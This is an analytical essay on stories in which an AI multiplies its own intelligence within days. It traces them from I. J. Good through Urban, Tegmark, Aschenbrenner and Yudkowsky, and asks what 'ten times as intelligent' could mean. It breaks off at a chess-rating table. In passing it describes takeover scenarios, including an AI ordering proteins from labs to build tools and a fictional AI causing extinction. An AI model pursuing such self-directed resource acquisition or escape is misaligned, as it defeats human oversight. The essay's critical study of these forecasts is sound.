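# Stories of AI multiplying its own intelligence within days, and what they assume

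## What the story says and the terms it uses

A cascade story is a story about the future in which an artificial intelligence (AI) reaches human-level intelligence and then repeatedly multiplies its own intelligence, typically within days. The argument behind it is more than sixty years old and goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good. Writers and speakers have since retold it to the public in many versions, with different numbers. Because the numbers matter, this section uses one set of them.

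An AI reaches human-level intelligence on day 0. On day 2 it is ten times as intelligent as it was on day 0, and on day 5 a thousand times.

The reference story, as it will be called here, is an illustration rather than a quotation. The AI's tenfold gain in 48 hours is about 3.3 doublings, or one about every 14 hours. Between day 2 and day 5 it gains another factor of 100, which is about 6.6 doublings in 72 hours, or one about every 11 hours.

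So the story's acceleration is modest. If the AI kept up its first pace, tenfold every two days, it would reach the thousandfold mark on day 6 instead of day 5. Nearly all of the speed is there from the start, which is hard to explain. On day 0 the AI is by stipulation roughly a person's equal at designing AI, as at other things, yet its intelligence doubles within the first day. Superior intelligence cannot explain that first doubling, so something else would have to, perhaps the number of copies at work, the speed at which they think, or an easy improvement that nobody had yet made.

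### Good's argument

Good had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. In December 1958 he gave a lecture at IBM, which the company printed the following June as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). Most of it concerns the anatomy of the brain and early artificial neural networks, but one paragraph near the end discusses machines that design machines. Good argued that if engineers build a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, its owners can use it to design a better one. At that point, he wrote, an "explosion" will clearly occur. He predicted that people will hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines and will no longer need to work. He thought that whether this leads to a utopia or the extermination of the human race will depend on how the machines handle the problem, so it is important to give them the aim of serving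 human beings.

In the same report, Good expected "only a very short transition period" from a world without any very good machine to one with a large number of superb ones. He thought that a mechanical brain would probably be of little use until it came near a critical size, and would then become useful all at once. His reason did not involve machines improving machines. It concerned a threshold on the way to a good machine, whereas the reference story is about what happens afterwards. Good also argued that work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

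Good came closest to naming a rate three years later, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He imagined engineers who first match the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then that of a baby at many times the expense, and then that of the baby Newton for a small further percentage in cost. They educate this machine, teach it its own construction and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Work on pressing problems, such as those of medicine, would then make "giant strides every month". In a note to the essay, "explosive" means far faster than ever before in any science. Good accepted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought the odds were against it. An editor of the volume cautioned that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would need a very long time to make headway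 on them.

The best-known version appeared in Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, quotes the central paragraph in full. It has four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
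2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first such machine is the last invention that people need ever make.

Steps 1 to 3 hold up fairly well. If people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, and it designs better than they do, it is reasonable to expect that it can improve on their work. Step 4 is a leap, because even an endless series of better machines need not amount to an explosion. If the first redesign brings a gain of 10 percent, the next 5 percent, the next 2.5 percent and so on, each machine is better than the last, but none is ever more than 22 percent better than the original. Good needed the gains to hold up from one machine to the next, and he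 gives no reason in the paragraph why they should. As Yudkowsky remarks, many people have since questioned the word "unquestionably".

Good's argument also includes no multiplier or duration. He did guess when the machine would arrive. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years to develop, multiplied or divided by one and a half, and in 1962 he named 1978. The cascade story adds "tenfold", "a thousandfold", "day 2" and "day 5" to his argument, and these additions need support of their own.

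### The terms

Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems do part or all of the work of building better AI systems, which then do that work better. The AI's share of the work can range from tiny to total. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), gives the example of Google making internet search 10 percent faster. Google's own staff spend perhaps half a percent of their working hours searching, so they would save 0.05 percent of their time and make the next improvement 1.0005 times as fast. This feedback would take a very long time to have a significant effect. If Google also drove its employees to work, fed them and organised their thoughts, and improved all of those services by 10 percent at once, the staff might become nearly 10 percent more productive, and the feedback might become noticeable. Bostrom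 uses the term "crossover" for the point at which a system's further improvement comes mainly from its own actions. Before crossover, an AI can literally be improving itself while people still do most of the work.

An intelligence explosion is an AI-driven acceleration of AI progress that compresses years of progress into months or less. Older definitions are looser. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) describe a chain of events by which human-level AI leads "fairly rapidly" to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole, without giving a number. Even under the tighter definition, an explosion that took ten months would qualify, although it would be some sixty times slower than the reference story. Evidence for an intelligence explosion is therefore not by itself evidence for a cascade within days.

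Yudkowsky also separates the intelligence explosion from a general speed-up of the economy. The economist Robin Hanson modelled a world in which computer owners can freely turn their machines into skilled labour by running emulations of human brains, and he found that the whole economy would double in a matter of months. That growth comes from adding workers, none of them smarter than a human.

A software intelligence explosion is one driven by better algorithms and training alone, while the stock of computer chips stays fixed. The idea depends on treating software and hardware as separate factors. A framework from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, does this by defining "effective compute" as software multiplied by physical computing power. Better ideas make each arithmetical operation count for more: one operation with the software of 2025 may be worth ten with the software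 of 2020, in the framework's own example. Nobody can build chip factories in five days, so a cascade story has to rely mostly on the software factor, plus whatever existing chips the AI can get hold of. Compare the rates. A tenfold gain in five years and a tenfold gain in two days differ by a factor of about 900. (The comparison supposes that "ten times as intelligent" means ten times the effective compute, which is only one possible reading.)

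Takeoff is the passage from human-level AI to AI far beyond human level. Bostrom sorts takeoffs by their length:

| Class | Length of the passage |
|---|---|
| Fast | Minutes to days |
| Moderate | Months or years |
| Slow | Decades or centuries |

The reference story, at five days, is a fast takeoff. A takeoff of three weeks would fall between Bostrom's fast and moderate classes. LessWrong Wiki's *AI takeoff* calls a takeoff "hard" if it happens over "minutes, days, or months", so one lasting six months is hard by that definition but moderate by Bostrom's. Two people who both expect a hard takeoff can therefore disagree about its length by a factor of a hundred.

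How long a takeoff lasts is also separate from how smooth it is. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* treats "continuous takeoff" as its own idea, drawn from researcher Katja Grace's work on technological discontinuities, which are cases where a single advance pushes progress far off its earlier course. The reference story has no single leap between day 0 and day 5, only one doubling after another, but the growth would still look like a sudden jump compared with the years before day 0.

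Bostrom concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, but did not rule out a slow one. The reading guide reconstructs his reasoning in ten steps that lead to a takeoff lasting "minutes to years", and marks some steps as assumptions the chapter does not state. That range includes both the reference story and a takeoff that lasts several years. The guide's author did not find even this broad conclusion convincing. One of the steps is that AI does not become much harder to improve between crossover and superintelligence, and the guide cites no page of the chapter to support it.

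### Four assumptions

To get from Good's argument to a thousandfold gain in five days, the story needs four things to be true:

1. Intelligence is a quantity that it makes sense to multiply by ten or by a thousand, or some other quantity can stand in for it.
2. Returns are high enough that progress does not slow. Each improvement must help with the next by enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding it.
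3. A round of improvement, from an AI starting work to the improved AI starting the next round, is short enough for the whole series to fit into days.
4. Computing power and experimental results are plentiful enough, and arrive soon enough, to feed every round.

Each can fail while the other three hold.

The phrase "a thousand times as intelligent" assumes that intelligence is a quantity that can be multiplied. One reader, commenting under *Superintelligence 6*, asked whether a computer is twice as smart when it extracts twice as many square roots in the same time, or smarter by some fixed amount when it can forecast the weather a few days further ahead. If intelligence is more like the weather forecasts, the phrase would be meaningless even if an AI improved itself rapidly and for a long time, with all the resources it needed.

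The philosopher David Chalmers, whom Yudkowsky quotes, states the requirement about returns as a "proportionality thesis": an increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. Yudkowsky describes a world in which this is false and calls the outcome an "intelligence fizzle". In that world, each further step in performance requires exponentially more computing power. Engineers can build a machine with the mind of the mathematician John von Neumann, but millions of copies of it achieve only slightly more than one. The gains would dwindle however short the rounds were.

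High returns do not guarantee speed. Yudkowsky describes the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942, as a simple case of a self-feeding process, though he says he is not arguing by analogy. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, so the reaction grew. But a small share of the neutrons came late, from the breakdown of short-lived fission products, so the neutron level took two minutes to double. If the prompt neutrons alone had produced the same 1.0006, it would have doubled every tenth of a second, 1,200 times as fast. The two cases differ only in how long each round takes. For AI, the reference story works only if a round that doubles intelligence takes about half a day, and a round that gains less takes less time. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* flatly rejects this, arguing that scientific and engineering projects do not run on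 such timescales, though it concedes that a simulated mind running much faster than real time might change that somewhat.

An AI that thinks quickly may still have to wait for computing power and experiments, which also limit how fast it can improve. Good observed in 1959 that understanding depends on both thought and experiment. The writer Kevin Kelly makes a related objection to fast takeoff, arguing that as thinking sped up, slower processes would soon limit progress. A project could partly get around this by buying more hardware. But another comment under the reading guide points out that if hardware was cheap and useful, a project that had reached human level would probably have bought plenty already.

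Yudkowsky's sketch of a hard takeoff includes a wait of this kind. After the AI has used up the improvements within its immediate reach, it emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories and builds its next tools from the proteins they send back. He notes that some laboratories advertise a 72-hour turnaround. One order would take up all the time from day 2 to day 5.

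## How the story is told to the public

The AI in Yudkowsky's sketch has to wait for a parcel of proteins. Writers for a general audience tend to leave out such delays, and their timelines vary widely. In one version, the AI goes from a child's level to far beyond any human in two and a half hours. In another, it takes most of a year.

The oldest well-known version appeared in *Life* magazine. *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970) reported on a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute. It quoted Marvin Minsky, an AI pioneer at MIT, as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away. The machine would then educate itself, reach genius level within a few months, and have powers beyond calculation a few months later.

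Tim Urban, who writes the blog Wait But Why, told a much faster version in his two-part essay *The AI Revolution* (2015). His AI starts with a four-year-old's understanding of the world and becomes 170,000 times as intelligent as a human in about two and a half hours.

The physicist Max Tegmark opened his book *Life 3.0* (2017) with a fictional story. A secret team inside a company builds an AI that is still worse than people at many things but extremely good at programming AI systems. They switch it on one morning, it redesigns itself repeatedly, and by nightfall they have put it to work earning money. Tegmark doesn't specify how many times more intelligent it becomes. The team then gradually takes over the world, which takes much longer than a day.

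Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote *From AGI to Superintelligence* as a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI about as capable as a person in every area. Aschenbrenner compares the step from AGI to superintelligence with the step from the first atomic bomb to the hydrogen bomb, which multiplied explosive yield by a thousand.

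Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. Its middle part tells how a fictional AI called Sable causes human extinction. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, a hostile review of that year's warnings, El Louadi (2025) traces Yudkowsky and Soares's argument to Good and Bostrom: first an intelligence explosion, then superintelligence, then lethal aims that nobody can correct.

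According to gentic.news' *Stuart Russell Warns of Rapid AI Self-Improvement*, Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, described an AI with an IQ of 150 that upgrades itself to 170 and then to 250. The outlet took this from a post on X by the commentator Rohan Paul and gives neither the occasion nor a full quotation, so the exact wording may not be Russell's.

| Version | Starting level | Multiplier | Time allowed | Mechanism named | How strongly put |
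|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minsky, as quoted by Darrach | Average human | None | A few months to genius, a few more to "incalculable" | The machine educates itself | Flat prediction |
| Urban | Four-year-old child | 170,000 times a human | About two and a half hours | Each gain makes the next one easier | "Could happen" |
| Tegmark | Below human in many areas, excellent at programming AI | None | One day for the first series of redesigns | The AI redesigns itself, version by version | Fiction |
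| Aschenbrenner | Expert AI researcher | 100,000 times the effective compute | A year or less | Millions of copies do AI research | "Strikingly plausible" |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, as summarised by El Louadi | None given | None given | None given | Intelligence explosion | Certainty |
| Russell, as relayed by gentic.news | IQ 150 | None; IQ 170, then 250 | "Very soon" | The AI upgrades itself | "Could" |

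Only Urban and Aschenbrenner give both a multiplier and a time, so only their versions have a pace that one can compare with the reference story. Urban's AI goes through at least 17 doublings in 150 minutes, or one in less than nine minutes. Aschenbrenner's goes through about 17 in a year, or one every three weeks. The reference story, with a doubling every 11 to 14 hours, lies between them. (The two writers are not multiplying the same thing. Aschenbrenner's number is for effective compute, and Urban's is for intelligence itself.)

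Aschenbrenner also explains his number. He supposes that AI companies could run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers, which would do a decade of human work in a year. He assumes that recent algorithmic progress has been roughly a factor of three a year, so a decade's worth is a factor of 100,000. He expects a millionfold increase in research effort to speed up progress only about tenfold, mainly because the AI researchers would have to share a limited supply of computing power for experiments. He concludes that this is "not an overnight intelligence explosion".

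Aschenbrenner uses the hydrogen bomb comparison to argue that a second step after a famous first one can matter just as much. He does not base his timetable on it, and it provides little evidence about speed. The step from the atomic bomb to the hydrogen bomb took seven years, and people did all of the work, since an atomic bomb cannot help design the next one. Explosive yield is also measured in physical units, so "a thousandfold" has a clear meaning for bombs.

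### The words attributed to Minsky

People who write about early AI hype often cite the *Life* quotation. Its key claim, as printed in the magazine, is that "the machine will begin to educate itself with fantastic speed". Muehlhauser (2016), in a study of past AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy, reproduces it with "will be able to" instead of "will begin to", a small slip that weakens the claim.

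It is doubtful that Minsky said any of it. Muehlhauser collects three reports of a denial. The historian Pamela McCorduck reported that Minsky wrote a long rebuttal and disowned the quotations. Daniel Crevier, another historian of the field, wrote that Minsky "vehemently denied" the prediction when he saw it in print. In an interview published in 1997, Minsky called the quotation "made up". He recalled agreeing with his colleague John McCarthy that an intelligent system might take four to four hundred years.

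Darrach was not a careful reporter. He called Alan Turing "Ronald" and misspelled the name of the robot, Shakey. He claimed that it could roam the moon for months without instructions from Earth, but according to Crevier it could barely get down a straight corridor. Darrach also described watching the robot at work, but Bert Raphael, one of the project's leaders, told McCorduck that the team was changing computers at the time and never demonstrated anything to Darrach.

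None of this proves that Minsky was cautious in 1970. His recollection came decades later, and the earliest source Muehlhauser found for Minsky sharing McCarthy's view dates from 1981. Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved "within a generation", so an early date would have been in character. But in the statements Muehlhauser quotes from 1961 and 1967, Minsky does not describe a machine that goes from average to genius in a few months. That jump is what makes this a cascade story, and Darrach is the only source for it.

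Darrach also wrote that he smiled at his own "instant credulity", as people do when they realize they have fallen for a clever piece of science fiction. When he then checked the prediction with other researchers, many thought the timetable wishful and asked for 15 years, but by his account all of them agreed that such a machine would come. He reports no opinion from them on the claim that it would go from average intelligence to genius in a few months.

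### Urban's two and a half hours

Kottke (2015), in *Superintelligent AI, humanity's final invention*, reprinted the passage on his blog. Urban introduces it by writing that many thinkers in the field consider a very quick move from AGI to superintelligence likely, then gives an example of what "could happen". A fast reader will easily miss that "likely" applies to a quick move in general, and that Urban presents the hours and the multiplier only as something that "could happen".

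In the first sentence of Urban's example, the first AI system takes decades to reach a low level of general intelligence. People do the work during those decades. Urban does not explain in the example why the next stage should take hours.

In the second sentence the AI understands the world about as well as a four-year-old. This is an odd place to start, because in Good's argument the machine improves on its designers' work by already being better than they are at design, which a four-year-old is not. The sentence would make more sense if the AI combined a child's common sense with an expert's command of programming. Urban doesn't mention any such skill, but Tegmark assumes something close to this in his tale, which makes his first step easier to believe than Urban's.

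In the third sentence, the AI takes less than an hour to produce a theory that unifies general relativity and quantum mechanics. This shows the reader how clever the AI has become, but producing the theory isn't part of how it became clever. The sentence omits whether the AI rewrote its own code or trained a successor during that hour, whose computers it used, and how it found out that the changes had worked. An AI might arrive at a candidate theory by thought alone, but physicists would want observations before they accepted it, and those take longer than an hour.

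By the fourth sentence, ninety minutes have passed and the AI is 170,000 times more intelligent than a human. Urban gives no source or calculation for the number, and a reader couldn't work it out from the rest of the example. Nobody would have looked for a source if he had written "many thousands of times", but a figure as specific as 170,000 reads like a measurement.

A few lines further on in Kottke's quotation, Urban writes that we have no word for an IQ of 12,952. This number does not fit with the earlier figure of 170,000. An IQ of 12,952 is about 130 times the average of 100, while 170,000 times the average would be 17 million. Neither calculation means anything, because IQ points do not multiply, but a reader has no other way to connect the two numbers. The most charitable reading is probably that both are jokes about size. A popular explainer can easily make this clear. *Superintelligence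 FAQ* (2016), for example, places rats at 10, chimpanzees at 30, the average human at 100 and Einstein at 200 on an imaginary IQ scale, and warns in capital letters that IQ does not actually work this way.

Earlier in his essay, Urban describes an AI at the level of a "village idiot" that improves its own intelligence until it reaches, say, Einstein's level. It then finds the work easier and makes bigger leaps. This illustrates Good's argument and has the same gap, since the work may also get harder. In the second part, on Wait But Why, Urban reports that doubters expect each further step to become exponentially harder, which could cancel the acceleration, but he does not settle the matter.

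The second part is also hard to reconcile with the example in other ways. Urban draws intelligence as a staircase on which each species has a step. He writes that a machine might take years to climb from the chimpanzee's step to ours, but only hours per step once it is two steps above us. That puts the slow stretch just below the human level, where he had placed the AI with a four-year-old's ability that needed one hour. He also insists that better thinking matters more than faster thinking, because a chimpanzee's brain running thousands of times faster would still not reach our level. So "170,000 times" cannot simply be a speed, and Urban does not offer another unit.

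In the same piece, Urban reports a 2013 survey in which Bostrom and a fellow philosopher, Vincent Müller, asked AI experts how soon superintelligence would follow human-level AI. The median answers were a 10 percent chance that it would take two years or less and a 75 percent chance that it would take 30 years or less. Urban guesses from these figures that the median expert would have given even odds of it happening within about 20 years, which is some 70,000 times as long as the two and a half hours in his example.

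Luke Muehlhauser, who had co-written a paper on the intelligence explosion with Anna Salamon, published a point-by-point reply to the essay. He was sympathetic to its account of the cascade, and thought that AI would get from AGI to superintelligence mostly or entirely by improving itself. But he questioned the basis for Urban's claim that most models of how people will get *to* AGI also rely on self-improvement.

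### What the form is for

Urban says he wants to move readers from the "I Like to Think About Other Things" camp to one that has a view on AI, even if that view is complete uncertainty. He thinks films have made AI look silly and that people find it hard to believe in something they have never seen. A story with a specific timeline is one way to address both problems.

Organisations that teach the public about AI risk have found Urban's essay useful. *Wait But Why* (Guan, 2015), written for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that Tegmark co-founded, recommended it as "a perfect primer for the layperson". BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI, has recorded the first part for a series of audio course readings.

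*Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), an explainer for the same institute, also connects the speed of AI progress to how much time people would have to react, but without using a multiplier. If AI gets better gradually at speeding up AI research, people may have a chance to intervene before the systems become dangerous. If an explosion starts at a threshold that nobody predicted, safeguards designed for a slow takeoff may no longer work. It would also be harder to agree on regulation and to have weaker AI models supervise stronger ones. Hastings-Woodhouse writes that it "remains unclear" whether an intelligence explosion is possible or likely. She reports one estimate that AI would go from human level in AI research to far beyond it in less than a year.

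This argument seems right, but it doesn't depend on a takeoff as short as five days. A parliament that takes two years to pass a law will be too late whether the takeoff lasts five days or ten months. The difference matters most to people closer to the AI. In ten months, an AI company's staff can notice that progress has sped up, run tests and stop a training run, and a government can send someone to look. In five days, they may manage a few meetings. So a communicator can use the slower story to show that laws and safety research have to come *before* human-level AI, and lose almost nothing. The fast story is necessary only for the further claim that nobody will be able to do anything once the takeoff begins.

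Hastings-Woodhouse also concedes that AI smarter than people could be an existential danger even without rapid self-improvement, though an intelligence explosion would make that danger more likely. She cites a 2023 survey in which 53 percent of machine learning researchers gave such an explosion at least an even chance. The survey defined it as technological progress becoming more than ten times faster over less than five years. A reader with Urban's example in mind could easily take the 53 percent figure as support for a much faster explosion.

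El Louadi, who teaches at the University of Tunis, argues that stories of imminent superintelligence do harm by distracting the public and regulators from things already happening, such as job losses and the concentration of computing power in a few companies. This claim about how audiences respond can be tested.

*Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025), by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich, reports three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Some participants read news headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, and others read headlines about its immediate harms or its benefits. The catastrophe headlines raised concern about catastrophic risks but did not lower concern about immediate harms, which remained the greater worry throughout. This is evidence against the half of El Louadi's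 complaint that concerns the public's worries. The experiments do not settle the other half, which concerns how regulators use their limited time.

The experiments also show that even a headline can somewhat affect how concerned people are. But a headline about catastrophe doesn't tell a cascade story, and people's concern doesn't show how fast they think AI will improve. To test the effect of the hours and multipliers, researchers would need to give one group Urban's example and another the same warning without numbers, then ask both how long they expect a takeoff to last.

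### Why detail persuades

People can judge a detailed claim more probable than a simpler claim that it includes. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named this the conjunction fallacy in a 1983 paper. In their best-known experiment, they described a woman called Linda who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. They then asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. Of 142 students, 85 percent chose the second, which cannot be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

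A second experiment in the paper is closer to the present case because it involved forecasters. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a congress on forecasting, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two powers would suspend relations. The average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent, more than three times as high, for the invasion and suspension together.

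In an essay in Read the Sequences, an online edition of his writings, Yudkowsky suggests that people average the plausibility of a story's parts when they should multiply, so a weak claim seems more plausible beside a strong one. He warns that futurists may therefore produce detailed histories of the future that sound far better than they deserve, with a few solid claims surrounded by many unsupported ones.

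Urban's example adds specific details to one solid claim, that an AI good enough at AI research could help to improve AI. In his story, an AI reaches a four-year-old's understanding of the world, produces a theory of physics within an hour, and ninety minutes later is 170,000 times more intelligent than a human. A takeoff of two and a half hours cannot be more probable than a takeoff of less than a year, which includes it. But the faster takeoff is easier to picture, and a reader may well come away surer of it.

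Even a modest story can be unlikely once the probabilities of its assumptions are multiplied. If someone gives each of the reference story's four assumptions an 80 percent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold, the chance that all four hold is about 41 percent. If each gets a 50 percent chance instead, the chance is about 6 percent.

The Poland experiment also allows a more generous reading. No forecaster saw both versions, so none contradicted themselves. Perhaps the people in the first group did not think of Poland, while those in the second group learned of a way relations might break down. If that route was realistic, the second group was right to give a higher estimate, and the first group's estimate was too low.

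Some cascade stories also show readers how fast progress could happen. Readers who had never considered that AI might do AI research learn of the possibility from the village idiot who becomes Einstein, which gives them a reason to think fast progress more likely than before. The detail "within an hour" gives no such reason, because it doesn't explain how the progress would happen. This suggests that details about how something could happen may deserve some weight, while those about only how fast or how much deserve none until somebody argues for them.

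Muehlhauser and Salamon were stricter in 2012 and told no detailed stories. They argued that many different paths lead to an intelligence explosion, and that people tend to underestimate outcomes of that kind. The same bias that makes people overrate the likelihood of one long chain of events also makes them underrate the likelihood that one of many short chains will happen. But their cautious phrase "fairly rapidly" doesn't help someone who has to decide between preparing for a week and preparing for a decade.

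### A possibility or a forecast

Storytellers have a good answer: a story can show that something is possible without forecasting it. A fire drill may assume a fire on the third floor at ten in the morning, but nobody takes that as a prediction. The detail lets people rehearse, and they would learn less from a drill for "a fire of some kind, somewhere."

The answer is sound, but the storyteller must present the story as a possibility and not slip into forecasting. To show that something is possible, rather than merely assert it, the story must also be made up of steps that we have reason to think could happen. We know that fires start on third floors, but nobody has yet shown that a mind can multiply its intelligence in ninety minutes.

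The *Life* quotation fails on the first count, whoever wrote it, because its prediction that the machine "will" be at genius level in a few months is unqualified. Urban mostly passes, since he writes "could" in the first part and "distinctly possible" in the second, and reports a survey that makes his example look improbable. He does less well on the second count because his example omits the steps by which the AI improves, so readers learn what a very fast takeoff would feel like but not whether one can occur.

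Tegmark does better on both counts. His story is clearly not a forecast, and he at least names the ability that starts the process, though he still assumes several successful redesigns in a single day.

Aschenbrenner does not need this defence, because he is openly forecasting. He thinks it strikingly plausible that AI would go from AGI to superintelligence in less than a year. He lists the bottlenecks that might prove him wrong, and readers can check his arithmetic.

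El Louadi objects that Yudkowsky and Soares present the whole chain from explosion to extinction "as certainty rather than probability". That is a fair description of their book's title. But they claim to know only the outcome, not the route to it, and they offer the story of Sable as one route among many. If so, their argument doesn't depend on the story's details, and showing that one of them is unlikely doesn't weaken the conclusion, which the book's other chapters have to support. Telling such a detailed story is somewhat ironic given Yudkowsky's own warning about detailed futures, but it doesn't contradict that warning.

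Even a careful storyteller has little control over how others retell the story. When Kottke reprinted Urban's example, he kept the word "could" but not the experts' 10 percent, which was in the other half of the essay. Russell's example has changed more in the retelling. The editors of gentic.news inferred from the words "very soon" that the jump to IQ 250 might take place within a single development cycle. They also said the IQ scores "ground" the concern in a concrete progression, although the article describes no measurement behind any of the three scores.

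## What "ten times as intelligent" could mean

Russell's three IQ scores show that the AI keeps getting smarter, but not how many times smarter, because IQ scores can't be meaningfully divided by one another. "Ten times as intelligent" has no clear meaning until the storyteller names a scale that allows such comparisons.

Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, sorted scales by how freely one can change their numbers without losing information. Three of his kinds matter for a cascade story:

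- An *ordinal* scale gives only an order. Geologists rate the hardness of minerals from 1 to 10, and any other ten rising numbers would do as well.
- An *interval* scale also makes differences comparable. Warming from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same increase as warming from 20 to 30. The zero point is a convention.
- A *ratio* scale has a true zero, so multiples mean something too. Length, weight and duration have such scales. One may change the unit, from inches to centimetres for example, but nothing else.

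The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* gives the example of an object at 60 degrees Celsius, which is not twice as hot as one at 30. In Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 140 and 86, a ratio of about 1.6. On the Kelvin scale, which starts at absolute zero, they are about 333 and 303, so the hotter object is about 10 percent hotter. To call an AI "ten times as intelligent", we would likewise need a scale of intelligence that starts at a true zero.

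An IQ score represents a person's rank among other people. Test designers give a test to a large sample, rank the results, and convert each rank into a score on a bell curve with an average of 100. They set the spread so that about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115. The top rank among eight billion people is then an IQ of about 195. Russell's 250 is above that, and an IQ of 1,000, ten times the average, would be a rank in a population larger than any that has existed. The designers could also have set the average at 0 without changing the tests, and then ten times the average would be 0.

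Stevens thought psychologists usefully assess intelligence on ordinal scales that try to approximate interval ones, and he saw no need to define zero intelligence. Ranking job applicants doesn't require a zero either, but a story in which an AI becomes ten times as intelligent does.

### Quantities that can be multiplied

One way to get a scale with a true zero is to fix the task and measure the time, computing power or other resources needed to complete it. Several readings of the reference story do this.

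The simplest meaning is thinking speed. An AI that thinks a thousand times as fast gets through a year of thinking in just under nine hours, but it could eventually have had all the same thoughts at the old speed. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reports the computer scientist Toby Walsh's objection that a dog will never beat a decent human at chess, however much we speed up its thinking. The objection is weaker against the reference story because the AI there starts at the level of human researchers, who do find better ways to build AI, whereas a dog makes no progress at chess.

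Walsh's dog is still a good argument against treating speed *as* intelligence. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum about measuring AI progress, points out that a company can roughly halve a model's response time by giving it more computing power, and that we wouldn't normally say this makes the model smarter. But speed matters at the extremes, since an answer from GPT-4 within a second is generally more useful than one from GPT-5 in a year.

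*Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) distinguishes a speed explosion from an intelligence explosion and compares what participants and outside observers might experience. For an AI sped up a thousandfold, a laboratory experiment that takes one day for the people outside would seem to last nearly three years.

Another reading is that the AI makes copies of itself. A thousand copies can test a thousand ideas at once, but they cannot do much to shorten a chain of steps in which each depends on the last, and some will duplicate the work of others. Economists call the loss from duplication the stepping-on-toes effect. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, an August 2026 paper by the philosopher Toby Ord, describes their models of this effect, in which research output depends on the number of researchers raised to a power no greater than 1. If that power were 0.5, for example, a thousand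 copies would get about 32 times as much done as one.

The third quantity is software efficiency. If it rises a thousandfold, the same chips can do work that would previously have taken a thousand times as many. The AI can use the gain to run more copies, run them faster, or train a better model. Running a hundred times as many copies at ten times the speed would use the whole gain.

Ord notes that recent models of recursive self-improvement often track efficiency, so the explosion in them is one of efficiency, or labour, rather than intelligence. He regards such a model as something of a lower bound, because the AI could also do research on making itself smarter. But he doubts that efficiency alone would be enough for every kind of task. Much recent progress has come from training AI on problems whose answers a computer can check. Even unlimited computing power might not make current kinds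 of AI good at tasks whose answers nobody has a clean way to score.

Finally, research output per day can be measured by how long the human researchers of day 0 would have needed to make the same progress. At a thousand times their rate, the AI makes nearly three years of progress every day. Ord considers a much milder case, a decade of progress every year, and thinks it would bring many of the dangers of an intelligence explosion even if the speed-up never grew. This measure is the most useful because it already accounts for duplicated work and time spent waiting on experiments. But it doesn't describe the resulting AI. The AI would make no progress in a day if human researchers would have made none in those three years.

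Bostrom's *Superintelligence* similarly distinguishes three kinds of superintelligence. A *speed superintelligence* can do what a human mind can do, only much faster. A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing group or system. A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. The first two can naturally be measured in multiples of speed or number of minds, but nobody has a unit for quality. Urban's "170,000 times" is meaningless because it has to refer mainly to quality.

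"Human level on day 0" can mean different starting points, depending on the kind of intelligence. A commenter under *Superintelligence 6* argued that an AI that reached human level purely through gains in quality would be superintelligent at once, because it would already have its other advantages. An AI that matches a person only because it thinks very fast, or because many copies work together, could still be well below human level in quality.

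A small gain in quality that nobody can quantify might have a larger effect than a thousandfold gain in speed. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* uses the footballer Zinedine Zidane as an example. He didn't run ten times as fast as a typical professional or kick the ball ten times as hard, yet the earnings and championships of the best players can exceed those of the rest by orders of magnitude.

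### Chess on two scales

Chess ratings predict results well, but "ten times as good" is ambiguous even in chess. Under the Elo system, a player rated 100 points above an opponent is expected to score 64 percent of the game points, with a draw counting as half a point for each player. In general, a player who leads by *d* rating points is expected to score 10^(*d*/400) game points for every one the opponent scores, so each additional 400 rating points multiplies that ratio by ten.

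The computer scientist Ed Felten, in Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), a post for the university's Center for Information Technology Policy, put the historical improvement of chess programs at about 50 Elo points a year. Suppose a program starts level with some opponent, who never improves, and then keeps up that pace:

| Years | Elo lead | Expected share of points | Points won per point lost |
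|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 1 |
| 8 | 400 | 91% | 10 |
| 16 | 800 | 99% | 100 |
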